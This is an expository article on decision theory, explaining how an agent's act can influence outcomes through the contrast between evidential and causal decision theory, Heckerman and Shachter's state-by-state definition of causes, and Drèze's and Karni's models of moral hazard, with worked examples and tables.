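# When an Agent's Act Influences the Outcome: Independence, Determination and Causal Decision Theory

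## Acts, states, outcomes and the question of influence

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when she is unsure what will come of her choice. Its modern form, shared by philosophers, economists and statisticians, goes back largely to Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Under its central rule, an agent values each act by its possible results, weighted by how likely they are. The act itself often changes how likely a result is, so a decision theory needs an account of when an act makes a difference to an outcome, and how much. Cases range from those where the outcome would be the same whatever the agent did to those where her act determines it. The two main schools, evidential and causal decision theory, differ on what "making a difference" means, and in some problems they recommend different acts because of this.

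### A decision table

The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* introduces the vocabulary with the example of a person who has found a mushroom that may be either a delicious paddy straw or a lethal death cap.

| | It is a paddy straw (0.8) | It is a death cap (0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Eat it | a good meal (+1) | death (−100) |
| Leave it | an empty stomach (−1) | an empty stomach (−1) |

The rows are *acts*, the options she can choose. The columns are *states*, each a full description of whatever, together with the act, settles what happens. Each cell holds an *outcome*, the result of that act in that state. The numbers at the heads of the columns are her *credences*, or degrees of belief, which run from 0 to 1 and behave like probabilities. The numbers in the cells are *utilities*, which measure how strongly she wants or dreads each outcome. Utility need not be money or selfish advantage,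 and a person's utilities can reflect concern for her neighbours.

The *expected utility* of an act is the average of the utilities in its row, weighted by her credences in the states:

$$EU(A) = \sum_i \mathrm{Cr}(S_i)\,U(O_i)$$

where $O_i$ is the outcome of act $A$ in state $S_i$. Eating comes to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−100) = −19.2 and not eating to −1, so she should leave the mushroom alone, even though it is probably a paddy straw.

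Sometimes no arithmetic is necessary. One act *dominates* another if it gives a better outcome in every state, and an agent with a dominant act can apparently choose it without consulting her credences at all. (Neither act dominates here, since eating is better in one column and worse in the other.)

All this assumes that the agent does not believe she can causally influence which state obtains. Joyce (2005), in *Decision Theory*, makes this a condition of a well-formed problem, picturing the agent as choosing the row while the world determines the column. The mushroom table meets the condition, because eating a mushroom does not turn it into a death cap.

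### The student who decides not to study

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a table that does not pass. A student wonders whether to study for an exam. If she is going to pass, she reasons, studying is wasted effort. If she is going to fail, it is wasted effort too. So she had better not study. With the utilities from *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, her table looks like this:

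| | Will pass | Will fail |
|---|---|---|
| Study | pass, no fun (1) | fail, no fun (−8) |
| Don't study | pass, fun (5) | fail, fun (−2) |

Not studying dominates studying, and using her credences in the ordinary way does not change this. If *x* is her credence that she will pass, studying has expected utility 9*x* − 8 and not studying has 7*x* − 2. Not studying is therefore better by 6 − 2*x*, which is at least 4 for any *x*.

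Her arithmetic is correct, but she mistakenly uses a single *x* for both rows, when her chance of passing depends on whether she studies. Suppose she is 90 per cent confident of passing if she studies and only 20 per cent confident if she does not. If each row is weighted by its own probabilities, the expected value of studying is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1 and that of not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

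Briggs (2014), in *Lecture 3*, calls a version of this argument a fatalist fallacy. Titelbaum, in *Decision Theory*, finds it in Shakespeare's Henry V, who responds to a wish for more soldiers. The king reasons that if his men are to die, there are enough of them already, and if they are to live, having fewer men gives each a greater share of honour. He leaves out the possibility that more soldiers could make survival more likely. Joyce gives the example of a party guest who notices that drinking is more fun than abstaining whether or not he has a car accident on the way home.

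Yet the pattern of reasoning is not always bad, and a table of utilities alone cannot show whether it is. Titelbaum takes an example from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in which a nation must decide whether to acquire nuclear weapons, knowing that its rival will follow suit:

| | War | Peace |
|---|---|---|
| Arm | −100 | 0 |
| Disarm | −50 | 50 |

Disarming is better in both columns, which is a good argument for disarming to someone who thinks weapons have no bearing on whether war breaks out. Someone who believes in deterrence, and puts the chance of war at 0.1 with arms and 0.8 without, calculates an expected utility of −10 for arming and −30 for disarming, and so prefers to arm. The two can agree about every utility in the table and still reach different conclusions, because they disagree about whether arming influences the chance of war.

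There are two ways to repair the student's reasoning. One is to keep her columns and let the weights vary from row to row, as in the calculation above; this was Jeffrey's remedy. The other, in the spirit of Savage, is to keep one weight per column and find better columns. Passing and failing are results of what she does, so they make poor states. Facts about what *would* happen under each act do better:

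| | Would pass either way (0.2) | Would pass only by studying (0.7) | Would fail either way (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 | 1 | −8 |
| Don't study | 5 | −2 | −2 |

If studying has no chance of making her fail, these credences fit the earlier ones: she passes with probability 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9 if she studies and 0.2 if she does not. The expected utilities are again 0.1 and −0.6. Not studying no longer dominates, because studying is better in the middle column. Her original table could not represent that column, which contains the only reason to study.

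Savage's remedy is more demanding for the agent, since she has to find suitable states before calculating anything. Titelbaum reports Jeffrey's worry that in some problems she may be unable to find any.

### Three senses of independence

The student broke the requirement usually stated as "the states must be independent of the acts." Here, "independent" has at least three meanings, which *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* distinguishes.

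A state and an act are *logically independent* if every combination is possible: the state with the act, the state without the act, the act without the state, and neither. Otherwise, some cells of a table would describe impossible situations. The student's table meets this condition, since people do pass without studying and fail after studying hard, so the condition is too weak to rule out her error.

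*Probabilistic independence* is a matter of the agent's credences. It holds when the probability of the state is the same whichever act one conditions on, so that

$$\mathrm{Cr}(S \mid A) = \mathrm{Cr}(S), \qquad \text{where } \mathrm{Cr}(S \mid A) = \frac{\mathrm{Cr}(S \wedge A)}{\mathrm{Cr}(A)}$$

for each act $A$. For the student this fails badly, with 0.9 in one row and 0.2 in the other.

*Causal independence* holds when the state would obtain, or fail to obtain, whichever act she performed. Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, build their theory on what they call counterfactuals, propositions of the form "if I were to do this, that would happen". On their definition, which Dorst quotes in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, a state is causally independent of the choice between two acts when it would obtain under one act if and only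 if it would obtain under the other. The student is 70 per cent confident that her table fails this test as well, since that is her credence that she would pass if she studied and fail if she didn't.

We cannot tell from the student's case whether a good table needs the probabilistic or the causal condition, because both fail there. But the conditions are different. Suppose someone tosses a coin of unknown bias and it lands heads. This is evidence that the next toss will also land heads, since it makes a bias towards heads more likely, but it does not cause the next result. The two tosses are probabilistically dependent but causally independent. If an act were related to a state in this way, a decision theorist would have to say which kind of independence she meant.

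### Two readings of one probability

An agent can also skip the states and weight the outcomes directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* has a neutral formula for this, which both schools can accept:

$$EU(A) = \sum_i P_A(O_i)\,U(O_i)$$

Here $P_A(O_i)$ is the probability of the outcome if the act is done. The dispute is over how to read that phrase.

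*Evidential decision theory* (EDT), whose classic statement is Jeffrey's, reads it as an ordinary conditional probability:

$$EU_e(A) = \sum_i \mathrm{Cr}(O_i \mid A)\,U(O_i)$$

The agent asks how confident she would be of each outcome on learning that she had done the act.

*Causal decision theory* (CDT) reads it as the probability that the outcome would have if the act were performed. With a double stroke to mark this second way of supposing something, a first version of the formula is

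$$EU_c(A) = \sum_i \mathrm{Cr}(O_i \,/\!/\, A)\,U(O_i)$$

Causal decision theorists make the double stroke precise in several ways, but the difference between the two kinds of supposing is familiar from ordinary thought. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates it with Nazi Germany's attempts to build a nuclear weapon. If Germany *did* have the bomb in 1944, something must have stopped Hitler from using it, perhaps sabotage, since he never used one. If Germany *had* had the bomb in 1944, he would probably have used it, and the war might have ended differently. In the first case we add the supposed fact to everything else we know, while in the second we change the fact and work out what would have followed.

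For the student, the two readings give the same numbers as long as her 0.9 and 0.2 reflect the effect of studying. They also agree in a wide range of other problems. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's article on expected utility, they agree whenever the states are probabilistically independent of the acts and an act and a state together determine a single outcome. The best-known disagreement is over Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has already filled a box or left it empty, based on a forecast of the agent's choice.

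EDT uses no causal notions, which appeals to anyone who shares Bertrand Russell's view that philosophy would be better off without the word "cause". But its conditional probabilities are ratios with $\mathrm{Cr}(A)$ in the denominator, so the agent needs a credence about what she will do while she is still deciding. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi both object that a deliberating agent should have no such credence. CDT can manage without one, but it needs an account of what would happen if she acted otherwise, and no formula in terms of her credences in the act, the outcome and their combinations can provide that account.

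### The grower

The role of influence is easier to see in a smaller problem than the student's. A grower can spray her crop at a cost of 1. The crop is worth 10 to her if it survives and nothing if it dies. It survives with probability $p_1$ if she sprays and $p_0$ if she does not.

| | Crop survives | Crop dies |
|---|---|---|
| Spray | 9 | −1 |
| Don't spray | 10 | 0 |

Not spraying is better by exactly 1 in each column, so a fatalist grower would never spray. The expected utilities are

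$$EU(\text{spray}) = 10p_1 - 1, \qquad EU(\text{don't spray}) = 10p_0$$

and spraying is better exactly when

$$10(p_1 - p_0) > 1$$

that is, when spraying raises the chance of survival by more than one tenth. The level of either probability does not matter by itself. If the crop survives 99 times in 100 with the spray and 95 times in 100 without it, she should keep her money, since the gain is worth 0.4 and costs 1. If the figures are 0.3 and 0.1, she should spray, though the crop will probably die anyway. And where $p_1 = p_0$ the fatalist happens to be right.

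Both schools accept the inequality, but they define $p_1$ and $p_0$ differently. A follower of EDT uses her credence in the crop's survival conditional on spraying and conditional on not spraying. A follower of CDT uses the probability that the crop would survive if she sprayed and the probability that it would survive if she did not.

### What "deterministic" can mean

Writers on decisions use the word "deterministic" for three quite separate things, and it is easy to slide between them.

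Sometimes they mean that *the act and the state together* fix the outcome. Savage assumes this, as does anyone who writes exactly one outcome in each cell of a table. This assumption is modest because the agent may not know which state she is in. Eating a death cap results in death, but eating the mushroom in the example could result in life or death. But the assumption can fail. If someone declines a bet on a coin and nobody tosses it, there may be no fact about how it would have landed. Several causal decision theorists, including David Lewis and Brian Skyrms, therefore let an act and a state fix only the chances of the outcomes.

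A much stronger claim, *deterministic dependence*, is that *the act alone* fixes the outcome, whatever the state. For the grower, this would mean in the most favourable case that $p_1 = 1$ and $p_0 = 0$, so the crop survives if she sprays and dies if she does not. Spraying then brings 9 for certain and not spraying brings 0. Titelbaum remarks that an agent who is certain what utility each act will produce can simply choose the act with the most utility.

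*Determinism* proper is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens, including the act itself. It does not imply that spraying saves crops, or that it fails to. Conditions before the grower's birth could have made her decision inevitable whether the spray was useless, half effective or infallible. But determinism complicates the supposition that she acts otherwise. If the past and the laws fix that she will spray, then a world in which she does not spray must differ from ours in its past or its laws, and a causal decision theorist who asks what would happen there has to say which.

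## Influence defined state by state

The grower's choice depended on two probabilities, one for each act. Savage's model starts from states of the world, which are more basic than these probabilities. It places all of the agent's uncertainty in the state, so the act and the state together determine the outcome. We can then look for influence one state at a time by holding the state fixed, changing the act, and seeing whether the outcome changes.

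### The omelet

In Savage's example, a man offers to finish an omelet that his wife has begun. She has broken five good eggs into a bowl. A sixth egg lies beside it, and he must either use it or waste it. He can break it into the bowl with the others, break it into a saucer to inspect it first, or throw it away without inspecting it.

| | Sixth egg is good | Sixth egg is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | six-egg omelet | no omelet, five good eggs destroyed |
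| Break into saucer | six-egg omelet, a saucer to wash | five-egg omelet, a saucer to wash |
| Throw away | five-egg omelet, one good egg destroyed | five-egg omelet |

The cook is unsure only about the egg. He cannot make a good egg bad, but the size of the omelet depends on both the egg and what he does. Savage defined an act as a function that assigns an outcome (his word was "consequence") to each state, so an act is a row of the table.

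He defines a state as "a description of the world, leaving no relevant aspect undescribed." The outcome in each cell is certain only because the states are this complete. If breaking a good egg into the bowl could still fail to produce an omelet because the pan might be too hot, the heat of the pan would be a relevant aspect and the table would need more columns.

### Building states when nobody supplies them

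The columns of the omelet table suggest themselves, and the cook can look at the egg. Most problems are less convenient. Heckerman and Shachter (1995), in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, set out to define causation using only Savage's acts, states and outcomes, and they give a recipe for constructing the states. Take a smoker who must decide whether to continue or quit, and who wants to know whether she will get lung cancer. A state has to settle what would happen under each of her acts. There are two possibilities under the first act and two under the second, which makes four states:

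| State | If she continues | If she quits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | gets cancer | stays healthy |
| 2 | stays healthy | stays healthy |
| 3 | gets cancer | gets cancer |
| 4 | stays healthy | gets cancer |

With $c$ outcomes and $a$ acts, there are $c$ ways to fill the first act's cell, $c$ ways to fill the second's, and so on, so the agent never needs to distinguish more than $c^a$ states. She may need far fewer. The omelet problem has six outcomes and three acts, so there are 6³ = 216 possible states, but the cook knows enough about eggs to rule out all but two.

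A laboratory could also describe the smoker more finely by measuring how susceptible her lung tissue is to tar, on a scale with infinitely many values. But if the problem mentions only two acts and two outcomes, even a complete description of her lungs can only place her in one of the four rows.

The repaired table for the student had columns of this kind, such as "would pass only by studying". It omitted a fourth column, "would pass only by not studying", because she gave that no credence. The same construction shows what was inside the grower's inequality. Her crop might survive either way, only with the spray, only without it, or not at all. Then $p_1$ is her credence in the first two states together and $p_0$ is her credence in the first and third, so

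$$p_1 - p_0 = \mathrm{Cr}(\text{survives only with spray}) - \mathrm{Cr}(\text{survives only without spray})$$

She should spray if the states in which the spray saves the crop outweigh those in which it kills the crop by more than a tenth. Heckerman and Shachter trace the idea of defining influence state by state to the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who in 1923 worked out how to compare the yields that different crops would have given on the same plot when the farmer had planted only one of them.

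### Responsive and unresponsive variables

Write $X[S, A]$ for the value that an outcome variable $X$ takes in state $S$ under act $A$. In the omelet, if $X$ is the number of eggs in the omelet, then $X[\text{good egg}, \text{throw away}] = 5$. A variable is *unresponsive* to the decision if

$$X[S, A_1] = X[S, A_2] \quad \text{for every possible state } S \text{ and all acts } A_1, A_2$$

and *responsive* if in at least one possible state it takes different values under two acts. The "possible" states are those to which the agent gives some probability. Two people can therefore disagree about whether a variable is responsive, and the disagreement is about the world, since they mean the same thing by the word.

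Cancer is unresponsive to the smoker's decision if she is certain that she is in state 2 or state 3. Any credence in state 1 makes it responsive. The definition therefore separates acts that might make a difference from acts that cannot, but it doesn't measure how much difference they make. For example, if a spray would save one crop in a million, survival is responsive to the grower's decision to spray, even though she should not buy it.

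Unresponsiveness is close to Gibbard and Harper's causal independence, but it applies their condition to every state the agent thinks possible, not only to the actual one. It also implies that the variable is probabilistically independent of her decision.

In the omelet example, the number of eggs in the omelet, the number of good eggs destroyed and the presence of a dirty saucer are all responsive, but the condition of the sixth egg is not. The timing of a variable matters, because "the number of eggs" could loosely mean either the number in the omelet after the cook has acted, which is responsive, or the number in the bowl before he acts, which is not.

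In an earlier paper, *A Decision-Based View of Causality* (1994), Heckerman and Shachter called the unresponsive variables the *fixed set*. They noted that an agent can, at least in principle, observe a variable in the fixed set before she decides, but not one outside it. For example, the cook could hold the egg up to a lamp before choosing, but he cannot count the eggs in an omelet whose size still depends on his choice.

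### The doctor's recommendation

An act often influences one thing only by way of another. Heckerman and Shachter take their main example from work by Joshua Angrist, Guido Imbens and Donald Rubin on medical treatments that patients may refuse. A doctor must recommend for or against a treatment. The patient may or may not take it, and may or may not be cured. With two yes-or-no variables there are four possible outcomes, and with two acts there are 4² = 16 states:

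| State | If the doctor recommends it | If she advises against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Complier, helped | takes it, recovers | skips it, stays ill |
| 2. Complier, hurt | takes it, stays ill | skips it, recovers |
| 3. Complier, always cured | takes it, recovers | skips it, recovers |
| 4. Complier, never cured | takes it, stays ill | skips it, stays ill |
| 5. Defier, helped | skips it, stays ill | takes it, recovers |
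| 6. Defier, hurt | skips it, recovers | takes it, stays ill |
| 7. Defier, always cured | skips it, recovers | takes it, recovers |
| 8. Defier, never cured | skips it, stays ill | takes it, stays ill |
| 9. Always taker, cured | takes it, recovers | takes it, recovers |
| 10. Always taker, not cured | takes it, stays ill | takes it, stays ill |
| 11. Never taker, not cured | skips it, stays ill | skips it, stays ill |
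| 12. Never taker, cured | skips it, recovers | skips it, recovers |
| 13. (ruled out) | takes it, recovers | takes it, stays ill |
| 14. (ruled out) | takes it, stays ill | takes it, recovers |
| 15. (ruled out) | skips it, stays ill | skips it, recovers |
| 16. (ruled out) | skips it, recovers | skips it, stays ill |

In the last four states, the patient makes the same choice about the treatment whatever the doctor advises, but his recovery still depends on the advice. For this to happen, the advice would have to affect the illness directly, perhaps by raising the patient's spirits. The doctor believes this is impossible and gives these states probability zero.

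Recovery is responsive to the recommendation, as the first row is enough to show. But now look only at the possible states in which the advice makes no difference to whether the patient takes the treatment, which are states 9 to 12. In none of them does the advice make a difference to recovery. Heckerman and Shachter express this by saying that recovery is unresponsive to the recommendation *in states limited by* whether the patient takes the treatment. In general, $X$ is unresponsive in states limited by $Y$ if, for every possible state $S$ and all acts $A_1$ and $A_2$,

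$$Y[S, A_1] = Y[S, A_2] \;\Rightarrow\; X[S, A_1] = X[S, A_2]$$

This amounts to asking the doctor, "If your advice wouldn't change whether he takes the drug, could it change whether he gets better?" Angrist, Imbens and Rubin call one instance of this condition the exclusion restriction.

A set of variables $C$ is a set of *causes* of $X$ with respect to a decision if $X$ is unresponsive to the decision in states limited by $C$, and no proper subset of $C$ would be enough.

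The empty set is not enough to be a set of causes of recovery, because it places no limit on the states and recovery is responsive. Taking the treatment is enough by itself, as we have just seen, so it is a cause of recovery with respect to the recommendation. The recommendation is also enough by itself, trivially, because fixing both the state and the act fixes everything, so it is a cause too. The two together are not a set of causes, because either could be dropped.

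When the test is reversed, recovery does not count as a cause of taking the treatment. In state 3 the patient recovers whatever the doctor says, but he takes the drug only if she recommends it, so holding recovery fixed does not hold his behaviour fixed. So far the definition agrees with common sense that the advice affects the patient's behaviour and that his behaviour affects his health.

### Causes relative to a decision

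Each of these claims carries the phrase "with respect to the recommendation", which Heckerman and Shachter think is indispensable. People often say that gender is a cause of breast cancer, but the definition also requires a decision that could change a person's gender. That decision could be a sex-change operation at birth, or microsurgery at conception that alters the chromosomes. Someone could reasonably believe that the operation would not affect whether the person later develops breast cancer, while the microsurgery might, and would do so only by changing gender. For someone who believes this, gender is a cause of breast cancer with respect to the microsurgery but not with respect to the operation, so saying only that gender causes breast cancer leaves out which change is meant.

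This suits a theory of choice, because agents choose between particular ways of changing things. Shachter and Heckerman's later essay *Why did they do that?* describes a patient with a serious disease. She would like the option of not having the disease, with no side effects, but she has to pick from the treatments that exist. What each treatment would change matters more to her than what her disease "causes" in the abstract.

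But the definition also has consequences that sound wrong. Suppose that some gene affects how the patient reacts to both the advice and the drug. The doctor's advice cannot alter his genes, so his genotype is unresponsive to her decision, and it follows that the gene cannot be among the causes of anything in her problem. To see why, suppose that a set of causes included the gene. Since no smaller set is enough, there would be a possible state and two acts for which the *other* variables in the set stay the same while the effect differs. But the gene also stays the same in that state, whichever act she chooses. The whole set would then stay the same while the effect differed, so it could not have been a set of causes.

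Heckerman and Shachter admit that this may seem unappealing. They answer that the decisions need not be ones anybody can carry out. To say that the gene matters, we can imagine a retroviral therapy that would alter it. With respect to the recommendation and this therapy together, the recommendation and the gene are causes of whether the patient takes the treatment. In *A Definition and Graphical Representation for Causality*, a companion paper from the same year, they present the original result as an advantage, because if the doctor can do nothing about the gene, she can decide what to recommend without first working out whether the gene causes anything.

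This answer works well for the doctor but less well for a geneticist. Her claims about the gene now depend on a therapy she has had to invent, and she could invent several that lead to different conclusions, as in the case of gender. The definition works best when the list contains the decisions the agent can actually make.

A second oddity is that two variables can be causes of each other. Suppose someone bets on a coin toss, and we record whether the bet matches the coin and whether she wins. The two go together in every state, so limiting the states by either variable leaves the other unaffected by the bet. Each is therefore a cause of the other with respect to the bet. Heckerman and Shachter reply that even slight uncertainty breaks the symmetry. If the person tossing the coin might cheat, then in some states the bettor loses whichever way she bets. Winning then stays the same while matching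 changes, so winning is no longer a cause of matching.

The coin example is not unusual. Suppose the doctor became certain that, for every patient who follows or defies her advice, the drug determines whether he recovers, either by curing him or by preventing his cure. That rules out states 3, 4, 7 and 8. In all the remaining states, whenever recovery is the same under both recommendations, so is taking the drug. Recovery would then count as a cause of taking the drug, only because the doctor had become surer of the drug's effects. Similarly, if her advice always goes on the patient's chart, the note differs whenever the advice differs. There is then no state in which the note is the same under two different acts, so the note passes the test as a cause of recovery even if nobody has read it.

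We can remedy both cases by adding a decision that separates the variables, as Heckerman and Shachter mention for the coin. If the doctor could also falsify the chart, we could compare advice in favour that she records honestly with advice against that she records as advice in favour. The note would be the same, but the patient's recovery might differ. So the definition can distinguish a cause from a mere accompaniment only if some possible state or available decision separates them. This limitation need not trouble an agent deciding between her acts, because the note and the recovery both respond to her choice, and that is all she needs to know to weigh them.

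### States that nobody can observe

The cook can find out which state he was in by breaking the egg, but the smoker can never find out which state she was in. If she quits and stays healthy, she may have been in state 1, where quitting saved her, or in state 2, where she was never in danger. Every state in her table specifies two outcomes, only one of which will happen, so each contains a *counterfactual*, a claim about what would have followed from an act she did not perform. A natural objection is that a theory of influence should not rest on facts that no observation could confirm.

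Heckerman and Shachter reply that their definitions require the agent to answer only restricted questions, such as "Will the outcome be the same no matter how I choose?" They assume that people can answer these easily and report that, in their experience, decision makers are comfortable doing so, though they cite no experiment. They also hold that the states are well defined even though they are unobservable, because the acts and outcomes determine exactly what each state must specify. And they point out that an agent can learn something about an unobservable state. A test of how susceptible the smoker's lungs are to cancer in the presence of tobacco smoke would shift her credences between the four rows without settling which row is hers.

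How much does she need to know about the rows? Suppose she puts the probability of cancer at 0.20 if she continues and 0.05 if she quits. Those two numbers do not determine her credences in the four states. Both of the following assignments fit them:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First assignment | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Second assignment | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.05 |

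Suppose also that cancer has utility −100 and quitting lowers her utility by 5. On either assignment, continuing has expected utility −20 and quitting has −10. She should therefore quit, and she can know this without deciding which assignment is right.

The difference between the two assignments matters when someone offers her a perfect test of which state she is in. With the test, she would quit only in state 1, since quitting brings no benefit in the other states. On the first assignment her expected utility with the test is 0.15 × (−5) + 0.05 × (−100) = −5.75, so the test is worth 4.25 to her. On the second it is 0.20 × (−5) = −1, so the test is worth 9. Her unobservable credences don't affect the choice between continuing and quitting, but changing them from the first assignment to the second more than doubles the test's value.

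This weakens the objection considerably, at least for simple choices, but it does not answer someone who thinks there is no fact about the other outcome. If nothing settles how an untossed coin would have landed, then no row of a table like the smoker's is the true one, and calling the rows well defined assumes what is in dispute.

### Letting the probabilities depend on the act

In Savage's model, the agent assigns each state one probability, whatever she does. Some economists instead treat familiar events, such as winning a contest or falling ill, as the states and let their probabilities vary with her act.

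Jacques Drèze began this work in his 1958 doctoral thesis and discussed it with Savage. His example, from *Espérance morale avec risque moral* (Drèze 1987), is an archer with a real chance of winning an Olympic event. For a stake of $100, the archer is indifferent between betting that he wins, betting that he loses and betting on heads in a coin toss. He might not be indifferent if the stake were $100,000, because with that much money on losing, he might aim to miss. Drèze borrows the insurers' term for this, *moral hazard*. The owner of a house insured for more than it is worth may similarly become careless, or even commit arson.

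Drèze starts from Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann's 1963 version of Savage's theory and finds the one axiom that rules such behaviour out. Suppose the archer knows that a coin toss will decide whether his $100,000 depends on winning or on losing. The axiom, "reversal of order", requires him to be indifferent between a toss before the contest and one after it, but an archer who can aim to miss prefers the toss first. Suppose he can set his chance of winning anywhere from 0 to 0.5, cares only about the prize, and gives it a utility of 1. If the toss comes after the contest, he shoots without knowing which result will pay, and his expected utility is 0.5 however he aims. If it comes first, his expected utility is 0.5 when the prize depends on winning and 1 when it depends on losing, an average of 0.75.

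Drèze replaces the axiom with a weaker one, that the agent never strictly prefers the later toss. In other words, early information may help him and never hurts. He adds that the timing should not matter when one of the two bets pays the same in every state, since that bet gives the archer no reason to influence anything. The other axioms stay, including the one that makes a prize equally desirable in every state. Savage's single probability then gives way to a closed convex set $\mathcal{P}$ of probabilities, and the value of a bet $f$ is the highest expected utility that any member of the set gives it:

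$$V(f) = \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \sum_i p(S_i)\,U(f(S_i))$$

Each member of $\mathcal{P}$ corresponds to something the archer might do, but the formal theory deals only with his choices between bets, not with how he shoots. Drèze notes that his theory does not cover agents who care how much effort they make, or a nervous archer whose aim gets worse as the stakes rise, because then the prize affects which probabilities he can reach. *State-dependent utility and decision theory*, a later survey by Drèze and Aldo Rustichini, extends the result to agents for whom the value of a prize depends on the state.

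Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, objects that Drèze never makes explicit how the agent exerts this influence. In Karni's own theory, the agent chooses an *action* along with a bet. For example, someone who has just had a cholesterol test may choose a diet and exercise regimen (the action) and take out health insurance (the bet). Her later state of health, which Karni calls an *effect*, determines what the policy pays. Effects determine the payoffs of bets, as states do in Savage's theory, but their probabilities can depend on the action. The theory also allows for facts that no action alters. In another of Karni's examples, a woman considers surgery because she may carry a mutation that raises the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. The surgery changes the probability of cancer but not the probability that she has the mutation.

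Karni drops two of Savage's assumptions. The first is that one set of probabilities applies to every act. Karni instead uses a family of distributions, one for each action, and the grower's $p_1$ and $p_0$ would belong to such a family. The second is that a prize has the same utility in every state. Karni argues that no pattern of choices could confirm this in Savage's theory. Suppose an agent seems to give two states a probability of ½ each. We could equally well describe her as giving them ¼ and ¾, with all utilities in the second state divided by three. This halves the expected utility of every act, so she makes the same choices. Karni therefore has the agent rank whole plans, which specify an action and a bet for each thing she might observe. These richer rankings are meant to determine her probabilities.

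Baccelli (2019), in *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility*, asks how much of Savage survives if the agent has influence that an observer cannot see. The usual view, which he quotes from Joyce and from the economist Peter Wakker, is that Savage's approach applies only if the agent has no influence over the states. Baccelli imagines a manager who decides whether her own employee wins a promotion. A stranger elsewhere in the company also has an even chance of one, which she cannot affect. An observer who knows nothing of her position offers her bets, in dollars:

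| | Both promoted | Only the stranger | Only her employee | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | 50 | 0 | 40 | 30 |
| Bet 2 | 0 | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| Bet 3 | 50 | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| Bet 4 | 0 | 50 | 10 | 100 |

With bet 1 the manager promotes her employee and collects 50 or 40. The best she can do with bet 2 is to withhold the promotion and collect 50 or 30, so she prefers bet 1. With bet 4 she withholds the promotion and collects 50 or 100, which is better than anything she can get from bet 3. But bets 1 and 2 differ only where the stranger gets promoted, and bets 3 and 4 differ there in the same way. Savage's *sure-thing principle* therefore requires anyone who prefers bet 1 to bet 2 to prefer bet 3 to bet 4. The manager's violation of it is sensible because the payoffs in the last two columns affect whether she promotes her employee.

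So Savage's axioms fail for the manager. Baccelli shows that the observer can still describe her bets in Savage's terms, as functions from states to payoffs, and represent her choices by Drèze's rule of taking the maximum over a set of probabilities. But the same rule also describes someone who has no influence, is unsure of the probabilities and always assumes the most favourable ones, so the observer cannot distinguish the two from their bets alone.

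The two approaches are easier to reconcile for the agent herself, who knows what she can do. Given the probability of each effect under each of finitely many actions, she can always build Savage's states from these actions and effects and assign the states probabilities that do not depend on what she does. The smoker's 0.20 and 0.05 are Karni's kind of probability, and both assignments to her four states reproduce them. If she uses only these two numbers, she does not have to choose between the assignments, but she cannot express the question on which they differ most plainly, whether quitting could ever cause a cancer that she would have escaped by continuing to smoke.

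## When an outcome is probabilistically independent of the act

The states in the smoker's table contain more information than her two probabilities of cancer. This is easiest to see when the two probabilities are equal, because an agent may then have no influence on the outcome or a great deal of influence that averages out.

### What unresponsiveness implies

A variable that is unresponsive to a decision is also probabilistically independent of it. Heckerman and Shachter prove this as their first theorem. In every possible state, the variable takes the same value under all the acts, so we can learn about the variable by observing the state but not by observing the act.

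In symbols, the agent's credence that $X$ takes the value $x$, given that she does $A$, is

$$\mathrm{Cr}(X = x \mid A) = \sum_{S:\,X[S,A]=x} \mathrm{Cr}(S \mid A) = \sum_{S:\,X[S,A]=x} \mathrm{Cr}(S)$$

The sums run over the states in which $X$ has the value $x$ under $A$. Since $X$ is unresponsive, these are the same states whatever $A$ is, so the right-hand side is the same for every act.

The last step replaces $\mathrm{Cr}(S \mid A)$ with $\mathrm{Cr}(S)$, which the definition of unresponsiveness does not justify. Heckerman and Shachter say that the state is independent of the act because it is unresponsive, but this applies the theorem being proved to the state, so the state's independence has to be assumed. Savage's model includes that assumption, but the assumption fails if the agent's act is evidence about a state she cannot alter, as in Newcomb's problem.

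The theorem also implies that if the probability of cancer differs between continuing and quitting, the choice makes a difference in at least one possible state. The smoker can reach this conclusion without checking each state.

The theorem does not extend to the limited kind of unresponsiveness that Heckerman and Shachter use to define causes. The doctor's advice affects recovery only through the drug, but a gene might affect both whether patients follow the advice and how they respond to the drug. If patients who defy the advice respond badly to the drug, then among patients who take it, those advised to take it would be more likely to recover, so recovery would be correlated with the advice.

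### A bet on a fair coin

Heckerman and Shachter use a bet to show that independence does not imply unresponsiveness. One person calls heads or tails, and another, who does not know the call, tosses a fair coin.

| | Lands heads | Lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Call heads | wins | loses |
| Call tails | loses | wins |

In each state, changing her call changes whether she wins, so winning is as responsive to her call as it can be. But she wins with probability ½ whether she calls heads or tails, so winning is probabilistically independent of her call.

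This independence requires her credence in heads to be exactly 0.5. If it were 0.6, she would win with probability 0.6 by calling heads and 0.4 by calling tails. In general, an outcome is independent of the choice between acts $A$ and $B$ when the states in which only $A$ produces it are exactly as probable as the states in which only $B$ does. The outcome is unresponsive to the choice only if both probabilities are zero.

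Decision analysts often draw *influence diagrams*, in which arrows represent probabilistic dependence. A diagram of this bet that leaves out the coin needs no arrow from the call to winning, even though the call is a cause of winning by Heckerman and Shachter's definition. They consider such a diagram good enough for the decision, but not for working out what would have happened if she had called the other side.

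### What it is worth to look first

Suppose that the coin has already landed under a cup, and someone offers to lift the cup before she calls. Seeing the coin won't tell her whether she will win, because that also depends on her call, but it will let her match the coin. Her chance of winning rises from ½ to 1. If a win is worth 1 to her and a loss 0, looking is worth ½. A friend who has bet that a stranger will win also has an even chance, but looking at the coin is worth nothing to him because he doesn't make the call.

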